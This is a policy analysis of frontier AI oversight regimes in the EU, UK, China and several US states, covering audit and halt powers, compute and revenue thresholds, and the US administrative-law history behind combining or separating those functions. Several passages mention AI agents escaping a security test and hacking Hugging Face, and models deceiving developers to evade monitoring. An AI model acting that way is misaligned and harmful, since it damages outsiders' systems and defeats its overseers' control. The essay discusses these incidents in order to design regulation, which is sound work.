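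In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a halt or a fine against either company.

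The investigations may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. But it is unclear which provision would take precedence. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers begin only when a model reaches the market and would not cover incidents like OpenAI's in July.

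Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urge the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. That seems a fair criticism of the first four months, because a request for information mostly produces more declarations. An evaluation under Article 92 would let the AI Office check those declarations.

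### Can the courts make up for combined functions?

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the same institution gathers the evidence, decides what it proves, orders the halt and imposes the fine. It also wrote the procedural rules. The Commission has a similar role in EU competition law, where it both investigates and decides cases. Critics of that system have long argued that an investigator who has spent two years building a case is poorly placed to notice that it is weak.

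The usual reply is that judges can correct the Commission's decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act (recital 169), and it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A 2011 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights supports this view. In a case brought by the drug company Menarini, the court accepted that Italy's competition authority could both investigate and fine companies, because courts could fully review its decisions.

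Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents on file, including confidential ones, but not the Commission's internal papers. Anthropic had no comparable chance to respond in June.

These protections are much better suited to fines than to halts. If the court finds in 2029 that a fine was too high, the company gets its money back, but if it finds that a withdrawal in 2027 was unlawful, the model is already obsolete and the customers have gone elsewhere. The court can substitute its own judgment for the Commission's on penalties, but it generally reviews other decisions only for lawfulness and annuls those it finds unlawful. Suing doesn't suspend an order, so the developer would have to ask the court for interim relief to pause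 it. For a frontier model, that early ruling would probably matter more than the final judgment.

Court review also does little when the Commission fails to halt a model it should have halted. A developer has good reason to challenge an order, but a hospital that fears an attack can't easily make the Commission issue one. The scientific panel can raise an alarm, but the Commission can decide not to act on it. This is a concern because the Commission is seeking a global AI agreement that would need American support, and the companies it may have to halt are mostly American.

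So the reply answers the objection about unfair punishment fairly well. It is less convincing about the risk of a mistaken halt, and it barely addresses the possibility that the Commission will be too cautious to use its powers at all.

### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. It has strong testers and, by agreement with developers, gets access to some models before release, as it did with Fable 5. It has no statutory right to a model or to a company's records. It doesn't set a pass mark, and it can't delay a launch even if its tests find problems.

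The UK's Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

An advantage of the voluntary approach is that a company may show more to testers who can't punish it. But a developer that expects an embarrassing result can offer the institute less time or a more limited version of the model, and British law gives the institute no power to demand more.

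Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can investigate an online service, fine it and, in serious cases, ask a court to order internet providers or app stores to block it. The Act covers some chatbots, but it is meant to deal with illegal content and protect children, not to address a model's ability to break into computer networks. Its blocking procedure is still relevant because Ofcom brings the evidence and a judge decides, whereas the European Commission does both.

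### China's review before public release

China comes closest to requiring a licence. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials review and test the service as part of the filing, and the provider waits for them to finish before launching it to the public.

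A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes what the assessment involves. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

The standard is public and numerical, so a developer can test a model against it before applying. But it mainly covers what a model writes. Its first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringements of privacy. A model such as Wren, the imaginary hospital hacker, could do well on much of this test if it avoided political topics. In 2025 the same committee published a governance framework that discusses misuse and loss of control, but the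 framework is only guidance.

The Interim Measures also do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, such as models it deploys only internally or in services sold only abroad.

The regulator publishes the services that have completed the process, 346 by the end of March 2025, but not those it rejected or kept waiting, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. A provider whose filing stalls may never receive a formal refusal, which leaves it in much the same position as OpenAI during the GPT-5.6 preview.

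Once a service is running, Chinese officials can order the provider to correct it, and can order it suspended if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. The provider can ask for an administrative review and then sue. However, the regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, and the courts are not independent of the Party, so a judge would be unlikely to reinstate a model that the regulator considered politically dangerous.

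### What three American states require

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, followed by New York's RAISE Act in December and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. Their main duties fall on large developers, which in Illinois means companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

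Each law requires such a developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new frontier model. The laws differ mostly in what happens afterwards.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
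| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million |

Illinois shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California also has a 24-hour rule for such emergencies. New York differs by creating a new oversight office. Dunne (2026) sees the three states' laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California provides transparency, Illinois adds the audit and New York adds the office.

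The Illinois audit checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The law specifies which subjects the framework must cover but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer with lax promises could therefore pass, while a competitor that promised more and fell slightly short could fail. This may encourage companies to promise less. Still, an auditor would have caught Larkfield's skipped safety review.

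The state laws probably cover internal deployment more fully than the EU's do. An engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks both before releasing a model and before using it extensively inside the company. Large developers must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of the risks of internal use.

None of the three laws lets an official stop a release. Suppose Larkfield's published framework rules out releasing a model that can break into hospital networks unaided, and Larkfield releases Wren, which can. The Illinois attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking the framework, but SB 315 doesn't let him order Wren off the market. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty of $3 million is 0.015% of a year's sales. The EU's maximum would be 200 times as much. A large developer is more likely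 to worry about the publicity than the fine.

New York came closer to limiting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The act was also meant to require audits. The final law contains neither provision. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Illinois also faced a fierce lobbying campaign, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join, but kept its audit requirement.

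The Senate's draft bill, if it passes, would override these laws.

### Suing after the damage

States can also sue AI developers. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A lawsuit gives a developer more protection than any other method in this comparison. The state has to make specific accusations in public and persuade a judge who took no part in the investigation, and OpenAI can answer the evidence and appeal. A lawsuit can also work as a kind of late audit, because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. But California sued about four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years.

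A judge can sometimes order a company to stop an activity before it causes harm, while a case is still pending, and occasionally within days. But the state would need to know about the danger in time and identify a law that the release would break. The three state laws help the state learn of dangers by requiring companies to report. They do much less to give it legal grounds for stopping a release, because none of them defines a model that is too dangerous to release.

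The table sets out who holds the main functions in each place. For the states, it covers only their frontier AI laws.

| Jurisdiction | Sets the standard | Examines | Can halt | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | EU legislature, with detail in a code of practice | AI Office and experts the Commission appoints | Commission | EU courts |
| United Kingdom | No binding standard for dangerous capabilities | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Nobody under an AI-specific law | No order to appeal |
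| China | Internet regulator and standards committee | Provider, then the regulator | Internet regulator | Administrative review, then courts |
| California | Developer, on subjects the law lists | No required outside examiner | Nobody | State courts, for penalties |
| New York | Developer, on subjects the law lists | No required outside examiner; an oversight office receives reports | Nobody | State courts, for penalties |
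| Illinois | Developer, on subjects the law lists | Independent auditors from 2028 | Nobody | State courts, for penalties |

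## Deciding which models, stages and measures the power covers

Anyone drafting a power to audit and halt models first has to decide which developers and models it covers, when officials can step in, and what they can order. If the scope is wrong, good testers and fair procedures don't help much, because the examiner may have no right to see the dangerous model.

### Counting the calculations

Most existing laws start from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but not its test scores. Even so, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends compute only as a first filter,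 which regulators should keep updating and combine with other measures.

Their caution looks right. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed on X that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A model can therefore be among the best in the world and still fall below California's threshold. One commenter there pointed out that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", so the threshold may still cover the very strongest models.

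Lowering the line to 10²⁵ would instead cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. The venture capitalist David Sacks objected to a 10²⁵ line in a bill Anthropic had drafted, saying that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Our World in Data reports that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the largest training runs grow at that rate, a line set at the frontier will be about 18 times too low after two years.

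How to count compute is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include compute that a developer used to generate training data, or a run that crashed and started again. They think lawmakers could answer such questions, but that states might answer them differently and developers would prefer the answers that kept their models below the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That argument addresses secret training, but not a developer that trains efficiently enough to stay below the threshold without lying.

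### Counting the money

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. They compare this with bank regulation, where the danger depends on how the whole firm behaves. A rule about individual models could miss, for example, a developer that lets a foreign government steal its training methods or one that combines dozens of small models into one powerful system.

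Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) combined the two approaches. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial condition addresses part of Sacks's objection, because a small startup would meet neither test. Anthropic added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

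The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Ted Lieu in the U.S. House, measures compute by its price. It covers AI systems whose development used computing that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The company offering the system, together with its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If cloud prices halve, $100 million buys twice as many calculations, so the compute threshold doubles without any action by Congress. This keeps smaller companies out, but it also lets more capable models fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

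Spending thresholds also go out of date. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company might have fallen below a $1 billion threshold in 2023, but it now spends that much on compute about every nine days. Some of that spending pays for serving customers rather than research.

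### Testing what the model can do

A capability threshold tracks the danger most closely, and the NSA director's classified hacking tests take this approach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put models on one numerical scale even if they took different tests. A legislature could use such a scale to define "close to the best". It would be less suitable for deciding what to halt, since a model could score highly just by being excellent at mathematics and chemistry homework.

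OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A model could become much better at hacking during that stage without any change in its pretraining loss.

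Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to capability triggers is that they would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. If a bad test result brings a developer under the law, the developer can most easily avoid that by not running the test.

Three invented developers show how much the choice matters:

- Sorrel sells office software. Its model took 2×10²⁶ operations and $250 million of compute, earns $2 billion a year and is poor at hacking. Sorrel spends $700 million a year on AI research.
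- Pelham has investors but no customers. It spends $3 billion a year on research, and only its own staff use its model, which took 6×10²⁵ operations and $80 million of compute. The model can break into a hospital network unaided.
- Finch has revenue of $40 million and a research budget of $150 million. It trained a model with the same hacking ability as Pelham's using only 8×10²⁴ operations, and plans to publish the weights.

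| Rule | Sorrel | Pelham | Finch |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June framework | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| More than $1 billion a year on research | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Can break into a hospital network | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

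Two of the rules cover only Sorrel, the one developer with a harmless model. Only the capability rule covers Finch, and it works only if somebody tests Finch's model. Companies like Finch are probably rare today, but the California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation.

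A sensible compromise is to use compute and money to decide which developers must be audited, and capability to decide which models officials may halt. Sorrel would go through an audit it didn't need, but officials couldn't halt its model just because it was expensive. Covering Finch would require a separate power, such as one to order a test when there is credible evidence of a dangerous ability.

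Someone also has to keep the figures current. SB 53 originally let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The state's technology department must still recommend updates every year from January 2027, as set out in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead have the homeland security secretary update its definitions by rule every year. This would be faster, but the secretary could also tailor the definitions to one company, so each change should probably come with notice and published reasons.

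### Checking at release or checking all year

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks release is the wrong main checkpoint. She told Axios in June 2026 that companies have strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so there will be pressure to finish any test required before launch quickly. She suggested regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. The case for checking at release is that it is a single event and the developer wants something from the public at that point.

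Her proposal would cover models that a company has not released. Anthropic's December charts include three such models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. An examiner limited to releases would have had no right to see any of the three. With quarterly checks, the examiner would see the first two at the start of October and the third at the start of January.

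Thieves might steal an internal model's weights, staff might misuse the model, or it might break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did. A company can also use an internal model to build the next one, so an unnoticed flaw could affect that model too.

Other proposals are moving in the same direction:

- A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic is at odds with other big technology companies over it, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports.
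- Anthropic's own framework asks for a risk report at least every six months, covering public models and any substantially riskier models in internal use.
- In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended independent testing through training, development and deployment.
- California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December, would bar the biggest developers from using a new model to automate their own AI research for a set period after its weights last changed. They could still serve it to customers during that time, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

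Regular checks give outsiders continuing access to a company's most valuable secrets, and a developer that knows the date can delay finishing a model until the examiners have left. If a model's capabilities jump suddenly two weeks after a check, the next scheduled one will also come too late, so the developer should have to notify the examiners when that happens.

A release check is still needed after earlier checks. Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, was suitable for the public only because of its extra safeguards. But an examiner who already knows the model can concentrate on its safeguards, which should shorten the delay before launch.

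### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a halt can do little. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the examiner should test it with the safeguards removed.

The AI Kill Switch Act handles this awkwardly. It covers companies that offer a model through a programming interface, hosted service or similar mechanism, so Finch, which only publishes files, would probably fall outside the Act even if it were much larger. A big cloud company that hosted Finch's model could be covered if the system met the $100 million compute test and earned the company enough. An order to the host would cut off casual users, but a capable attacker could still run the model on rented or stolen machines.

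As a compromise, the developer could offer a hosted version for a few months before publishing the weights. Officials would get evidence from real use while they could still act on it. But independent researchers, and companies that want to run the model on their own machines, would have to wait even if the model was harmless. If a developer abroad published similar weights in the meantime, the delay would achieve little.

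### From a correction order to a shutdown

A power that offers only "allow" or "shut down" pushes officials towards overreacting or doing nothing. Anthropic's framework lists fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act describes finer steps, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability and moving users to an earlier version. Put together, the options run roughly from mild to severe:

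| Measure | How reversible it is | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Order to correct a fault | Easily reversible | Usually little |
| Fine | The state can repay it | Nothing directly |
| Staged access for chosen users | Officials can widen access within days | Others wait, and chosen firms get a head start |
| Throttling, or disabling one capability | Almost immediately reversible | Slower service, or refusals of some legitimate work |
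| Return to an earlier version | Reversible, with some technical work | Weaker results, and some products may break |
| Bar on release | Reversible, but the lost time is gone | They miss the benefits but lose no existing service |
| Full shutdown | Technically reversible, but customers may not return | Everything that depends on the model stops |

The best measure depends on the danger, so officials shouldn't have to try them in a fixed order. A fine is useless against a developer about to publish dangerous weights. It can also be too small to enforce a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act caps the fine for defying an emergency order at $20 million a day, while a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. Sensibly, the bill also lets the government go to court.

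Measures milder than a full shutdown are possible only if the developer has built the tools for them. In June 2026 Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so a restriction on some users became a shutdown for everyone. Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to cut off particular accounts or patterns of use. If Anthropic had already had a crude switch of that kind, it might have blocked only security-related coding while it trained its new classifier.

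Severe measures should also need stronger grounds than mild ones. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would allow officials to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates argued the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop, and that the company said it would revise it. A high bar is defensible for shutting down a service that millions of people use, but it makes much less sense for a two-week delay before launch, when users have little to lose and evidence is still limited.

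The secretary can use the emergency power in Lieu's bill only after deciding that a serious incident has already occurred, so an alarming test wouldn't be enough for the secretary to block Larkfield's release of Wren.

### Signs of a badly drawn scope

A company might train several models just under the compute threshold and sell them as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that companies will build such systems and try to stay just below thresholds, though they don't document a case of deliberate evasion. A company could also call a major upgrade "version 5.1" to avoid a check on new models, move its research to a subsidiary with no revenue, or give the model away with its office software and argue that the software earned the money.

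Good drafting can close some of these gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act counts affiliates' revenue, so a company gains less by splitting itself up. Anthropic's framework requires a new safety document when a model for general access is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards, whatever the model is called. A similar rule for combined systems would require the examiner to test the product customers use, with all its models and tools.

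A serious incident can also expose a gap that nobody was trying to exploit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Anthropic's framework might have missed the attack too. The framework counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify separately.

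Lieu's bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a security evaluation when they attacked. The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the agents had left the controlled environment by then. A clearer rule would exempt what a model does inside a test and cover anything it does to outsiders' computers.

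## Combining the functions in one executive body or dividing them

Once Congress has settled which models a halting power covers and what officials may order, it still has to decide whether one agency should set the standard, test the models, order halts and enforce them, or whether different bodies should do those jobs. Americans had a similar argument over the Constitution in the 1780s, and again in the 1930s, when Congress was setting up commissions to regulate stock markets, radio and airlines.

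Whether the president controls the agency is a separate choice. James Landis, the best-known defender of agencies with combined functions, wanted them to be largely independent of the White House. The Brownlow Committee, his main opponent, wanted to split the same agencies in two and put one half under the president.

### Landis and the expert agency

Landis helped design the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, and later served on it. In *The Administrative Process* (1938), he defended agencies that write rules, investigate companies and judge the resulting cases. Fuchs (1939) explained in a review of the book that Landis thought regulating an industry had more in common with managing a business than with the older work of government. A court hears about an industry only when somebody sues, while an agency follows it all year and can use what it learns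 in one investigation to write a better rule.

This argument fits frontier models well. Examiners who have tested ten models can tell routine jailbreaks from alarming ones, and an official who works with those examiners every week is less likely to misread their report.

Landis also answered critics who disliked seeing one agency both prosecute and judge. He argued that in most cases the prosecution itself does the good or the harm, whatever the final decision, so moving the judges elsewhere would leave the main problem in place. He preferred to divide the labour inside the agency and hire professional staff. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 supports his point about prosecution, because the company lost 18 days of sales without any judge ruling on the case.

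Landis had less faith in politicians. *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* (Cuéllar, 2015) quotes his complaint that professionalism in agencies under political control had sometimes suffered "at the hands of political superiors". Landis also doubted that putting an agency inside a department made anyone more accountable. He thought the secretary had too many other duties to control the agency, and the bureau chief who did control it lacked the standing to answer for its policies. Something similar happened in July 2026, when Kessler told Congress that the risk analysis behind Lutnick's letter was CAISI's job.

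Landis later changed his mind about independence. After the war he chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, and tried to block their expansion. The airlines fought his reappointment, and President Truman declined to nominate him again. By 1960, when he advised President-elect Kennedy on regulation, Landis favoured a larger role for the president. Ritchie's *Reforming the Regulatory Process* traces the change to his time at the Board and his later work as a lawyer for a party with business before the Board.

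### Hamilton on speed and blame

Alexander Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 70*, argued against having two presidents or making a single president get a council's consent. One person, he wrote, is better than a group at "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch".

Federalist No. 70 argues that sharing a decision makes it harder to assign blame, because each person can say that the others overruled him and the public can't easily check. In New York, the governor shared the power to appoint officials with a council, and after some scandalous appointments each blamed the other. The same could happen if one body examined AI models and another failed to halt a model that should have been stopped. The examiner could point to a warning deep in its report, and the decider could reply that the summary was reassuring.

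Hamilton's argument doesn't cover all six functions. He wanted unity in the executive, but he thought quick decisions in a legislature were more often harmful than useful. He didn't propose that the president also make the laws or judge the cases. His essay supports giving one named official the power to order a halt, but not the power to write the standard or hear the appeal.

Two of the advantages he claimed also conflict with each other. Everyone knew that Lutnick had signed the June letter, so there was a single person to blame. But because Lutnick kept his evidence secret, the public couldn't tell whether he deserved the blame.

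Defenders of executive control also argue that fewer people need to see classified evidence if the examiner and the decider both work inside the executive. The National Security Agency runs the hacking tests, for example, and intelligence agencies may know that foreign spies are trying to steal a particular model. Limiting access to such secrets is an advantage, but officials can also give outsiders security clearances. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have ruled on secret wiretap applications since the late 1970s. They usually hear only from the government, so a similar arrangement for AI would need a lawyer with a clearance to argue the developer's side.

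### Madison and the Brownlow Committee on mixed powers

James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 47*, called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", but he accepted some mixing of them. He reviewed the state constitutions and found that none kept the three branches completely apart. He thought the danger came when whoever held all the power of one branch also held all the power of another.

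By that test, Congress could let one agency write the safety standard, examine models, order halts and enforce them, as long as Congress could still change the law and courts could still reverse the orders. But as with the EU's courts, a reversal may come only after the model is obsolete.

Madison also complained that no state had done enough to maintain in practice the separation "delineated on paper". To solve this, *The Federalist No. 51*, which most historians credit to him, proposes arranging the government so that its parts keep one another in place, which requires officials who don't depend on their rivals for their jobs or pay. CAISI and the export control bureau are separate offices, but both answer to the Commerce Secretary, so neither is well placed to resist him.

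The President's Committee on Administrative Management (1937), usually called the Brownlow Committee, made the sharpest attack on combined agencies. Franklin Roosevelt had asked its three experts to study the executive branch. They objected that commissioners served as both prosecutors and judges, so even an honest commission would be suspected of merely rationalising the accusation it had already made.

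The committee proposed to move each commission into a government department and divide it:

- An administrative section would write rules, investigate and prepare the record of each case. It would answer to the department's secretary and, through him, to the president.
- A judicial section would decide the cases. Its members would serve long, staggered terms, and the president could remove them only for reasons set out in the statute.

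In cases that needed quick and routine action, the administrative section would decide first and the judicial section would hear appeals on questions of law. That version could suit an urgent halt, but a developer would probably dispute the facts as well as the law.

The plan also served Roosevelt's interests. According to Cuéllar, his administration used the committee's rhetoric to expand White House control over the commissions. Congress never adopted the plan, and in 1946 it settled for the milder separation in the Administrative Procedure Act.

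### Barkow on capture

Madison and Brownlow worried about officials with too much power over private citizens. Rachel Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, is more concerned with capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. She gives several causes. Companies can afford to watch an agency closely and sue it. They can also lobby the legislators who control its budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in the 1990s, described constant threats of budget cuts if the SEC regulated aggressively. Officials may hope for a job in the industry later, and the companies hold most of the information the agency needs.

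All of this applies to AI, and the difference in resources is enormous. CAISI's annual budget would have paid for just over two hours of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026.

The traditional protection is a rule that the president can remove an agency's heads only for cause. Barkow thinks this helps less than lawyers assume. Officials usually resign when a president asks them to, the average appointee leaves after about two years, and those from the president's party mostly want to support his agenda. She cites a study of the Federal Communications Commission which found that partisanship accounted for roughly 75% of its non-unanimous decisions. The rule also doesn't stop a president from letting an official's term run out, which is how Truman got rid of Landis at the aviation board.

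Barkow would also look at where an agency gets its money, which jobs its officials may take after they leave, and whether it can publish information that embarrasses powerful people. She suggests Congress could place an advocate for the public inside the agency. These safeguards would work in either a combined or a divided system. A divided system without them might give companies several weak bodies to influence instead of one.

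Her theory is about industries whose companies want the same things from regulators, and AI companies don't always agree. Amazon reported Anthropic's model to the government, and Anthropic supports testing rules that some competitors oppose. Still, the largest developers might all welcome a standard that newcomers couldn't afford to meet.

Nicholas Bagley (2010) pointed out in *Agency Hygiene* that Barkow also says little about agencies that industry has already captured. Congress could redesign them, but Bagley warns that this might take a very long time.

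### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1974

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. In the early 1970s, public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's researchers doubted its safety rules, and that managers had discouraged them from speaking openly. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave research and promotion to a new energy agency, and licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the old regulatory staff and rules.

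Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission led by John Kemeny to investigate the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators. Giving the same staff a new name and a narrower mission had not been enough to change how they worked.

Kemeny's commission also thought that five commissioners with equal votes managed the agency badly, and recommended a single administrator. President Carter kept all five, but under his 1980 reorganisation plan the chairman alone runs the response to an emergency at a particular plant and can issue orders without a vote. The NRC therefore follows Hamilton in an emergency, though the commissioners still decide most other important matters as a group.

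Many critics later complained that the NRC was too slow and cautious. People blame a regulator responsible only for safety when an accident happens, but rarely when a good reactor goes unbuilt. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the 1974 split, because high interest rates, weak demand for electricity and the new rules after Three Mile Island also held back construction.

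### The accident investigators, 1974

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. At first it made its own findings but relied on the transport department for money and administrative support. That department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and might be held responsible for a crash.

In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the pilots managed to land. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door and to the cabin floor above it, but the FAA let the manufacturer make improvements voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974, a cargo door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. Later that year, Congress removed the Board from the Department of Transportation. Congress wrote in the law that no agency could do the Board's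 work properly "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other department".

The Board can now criticise the FAA without risking its own budget. The transport secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days, but may reject them or delay acting on them. Five months after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, the Board recommended that the FAA reduce flammable vapour in aircraft tanks. The FAA did not issue its final rule requiring a remedy until July 2008, more than eleven years later.

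### The Minerals Management Service, 2010 and 2011

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars from them and enforced safety on their rigs. In May 2010, the department's inspector general reported that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies they regulated, mostly several years earlier. Barkow cites the service's weak oversight as an example of the need to prevent regulatory capture.

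By then the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar divided the service into three. He separated the revenue office in October 2010 and put leasing and safety into different bureaus a year later.

All three still belonged to the Interior Department, and the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary. The presidential commission that investigated the spill had recommended an independent safety agency within the department, with a technically qualified head whose fixed term would run across administrations, but Congress didn't enact that.

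In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental checks and enforcement. The bureau was still using some procedures from before the disaster. The split had also created more work where the two bureaus' responsibilities met, because one approved a company's exploration plan and the other approved its drilling permit. A temporary drilling ban and stricter rules caused most of the slowdown in offshore permits after the spill, and Salazar would probably have wanted both without any reorganisation.

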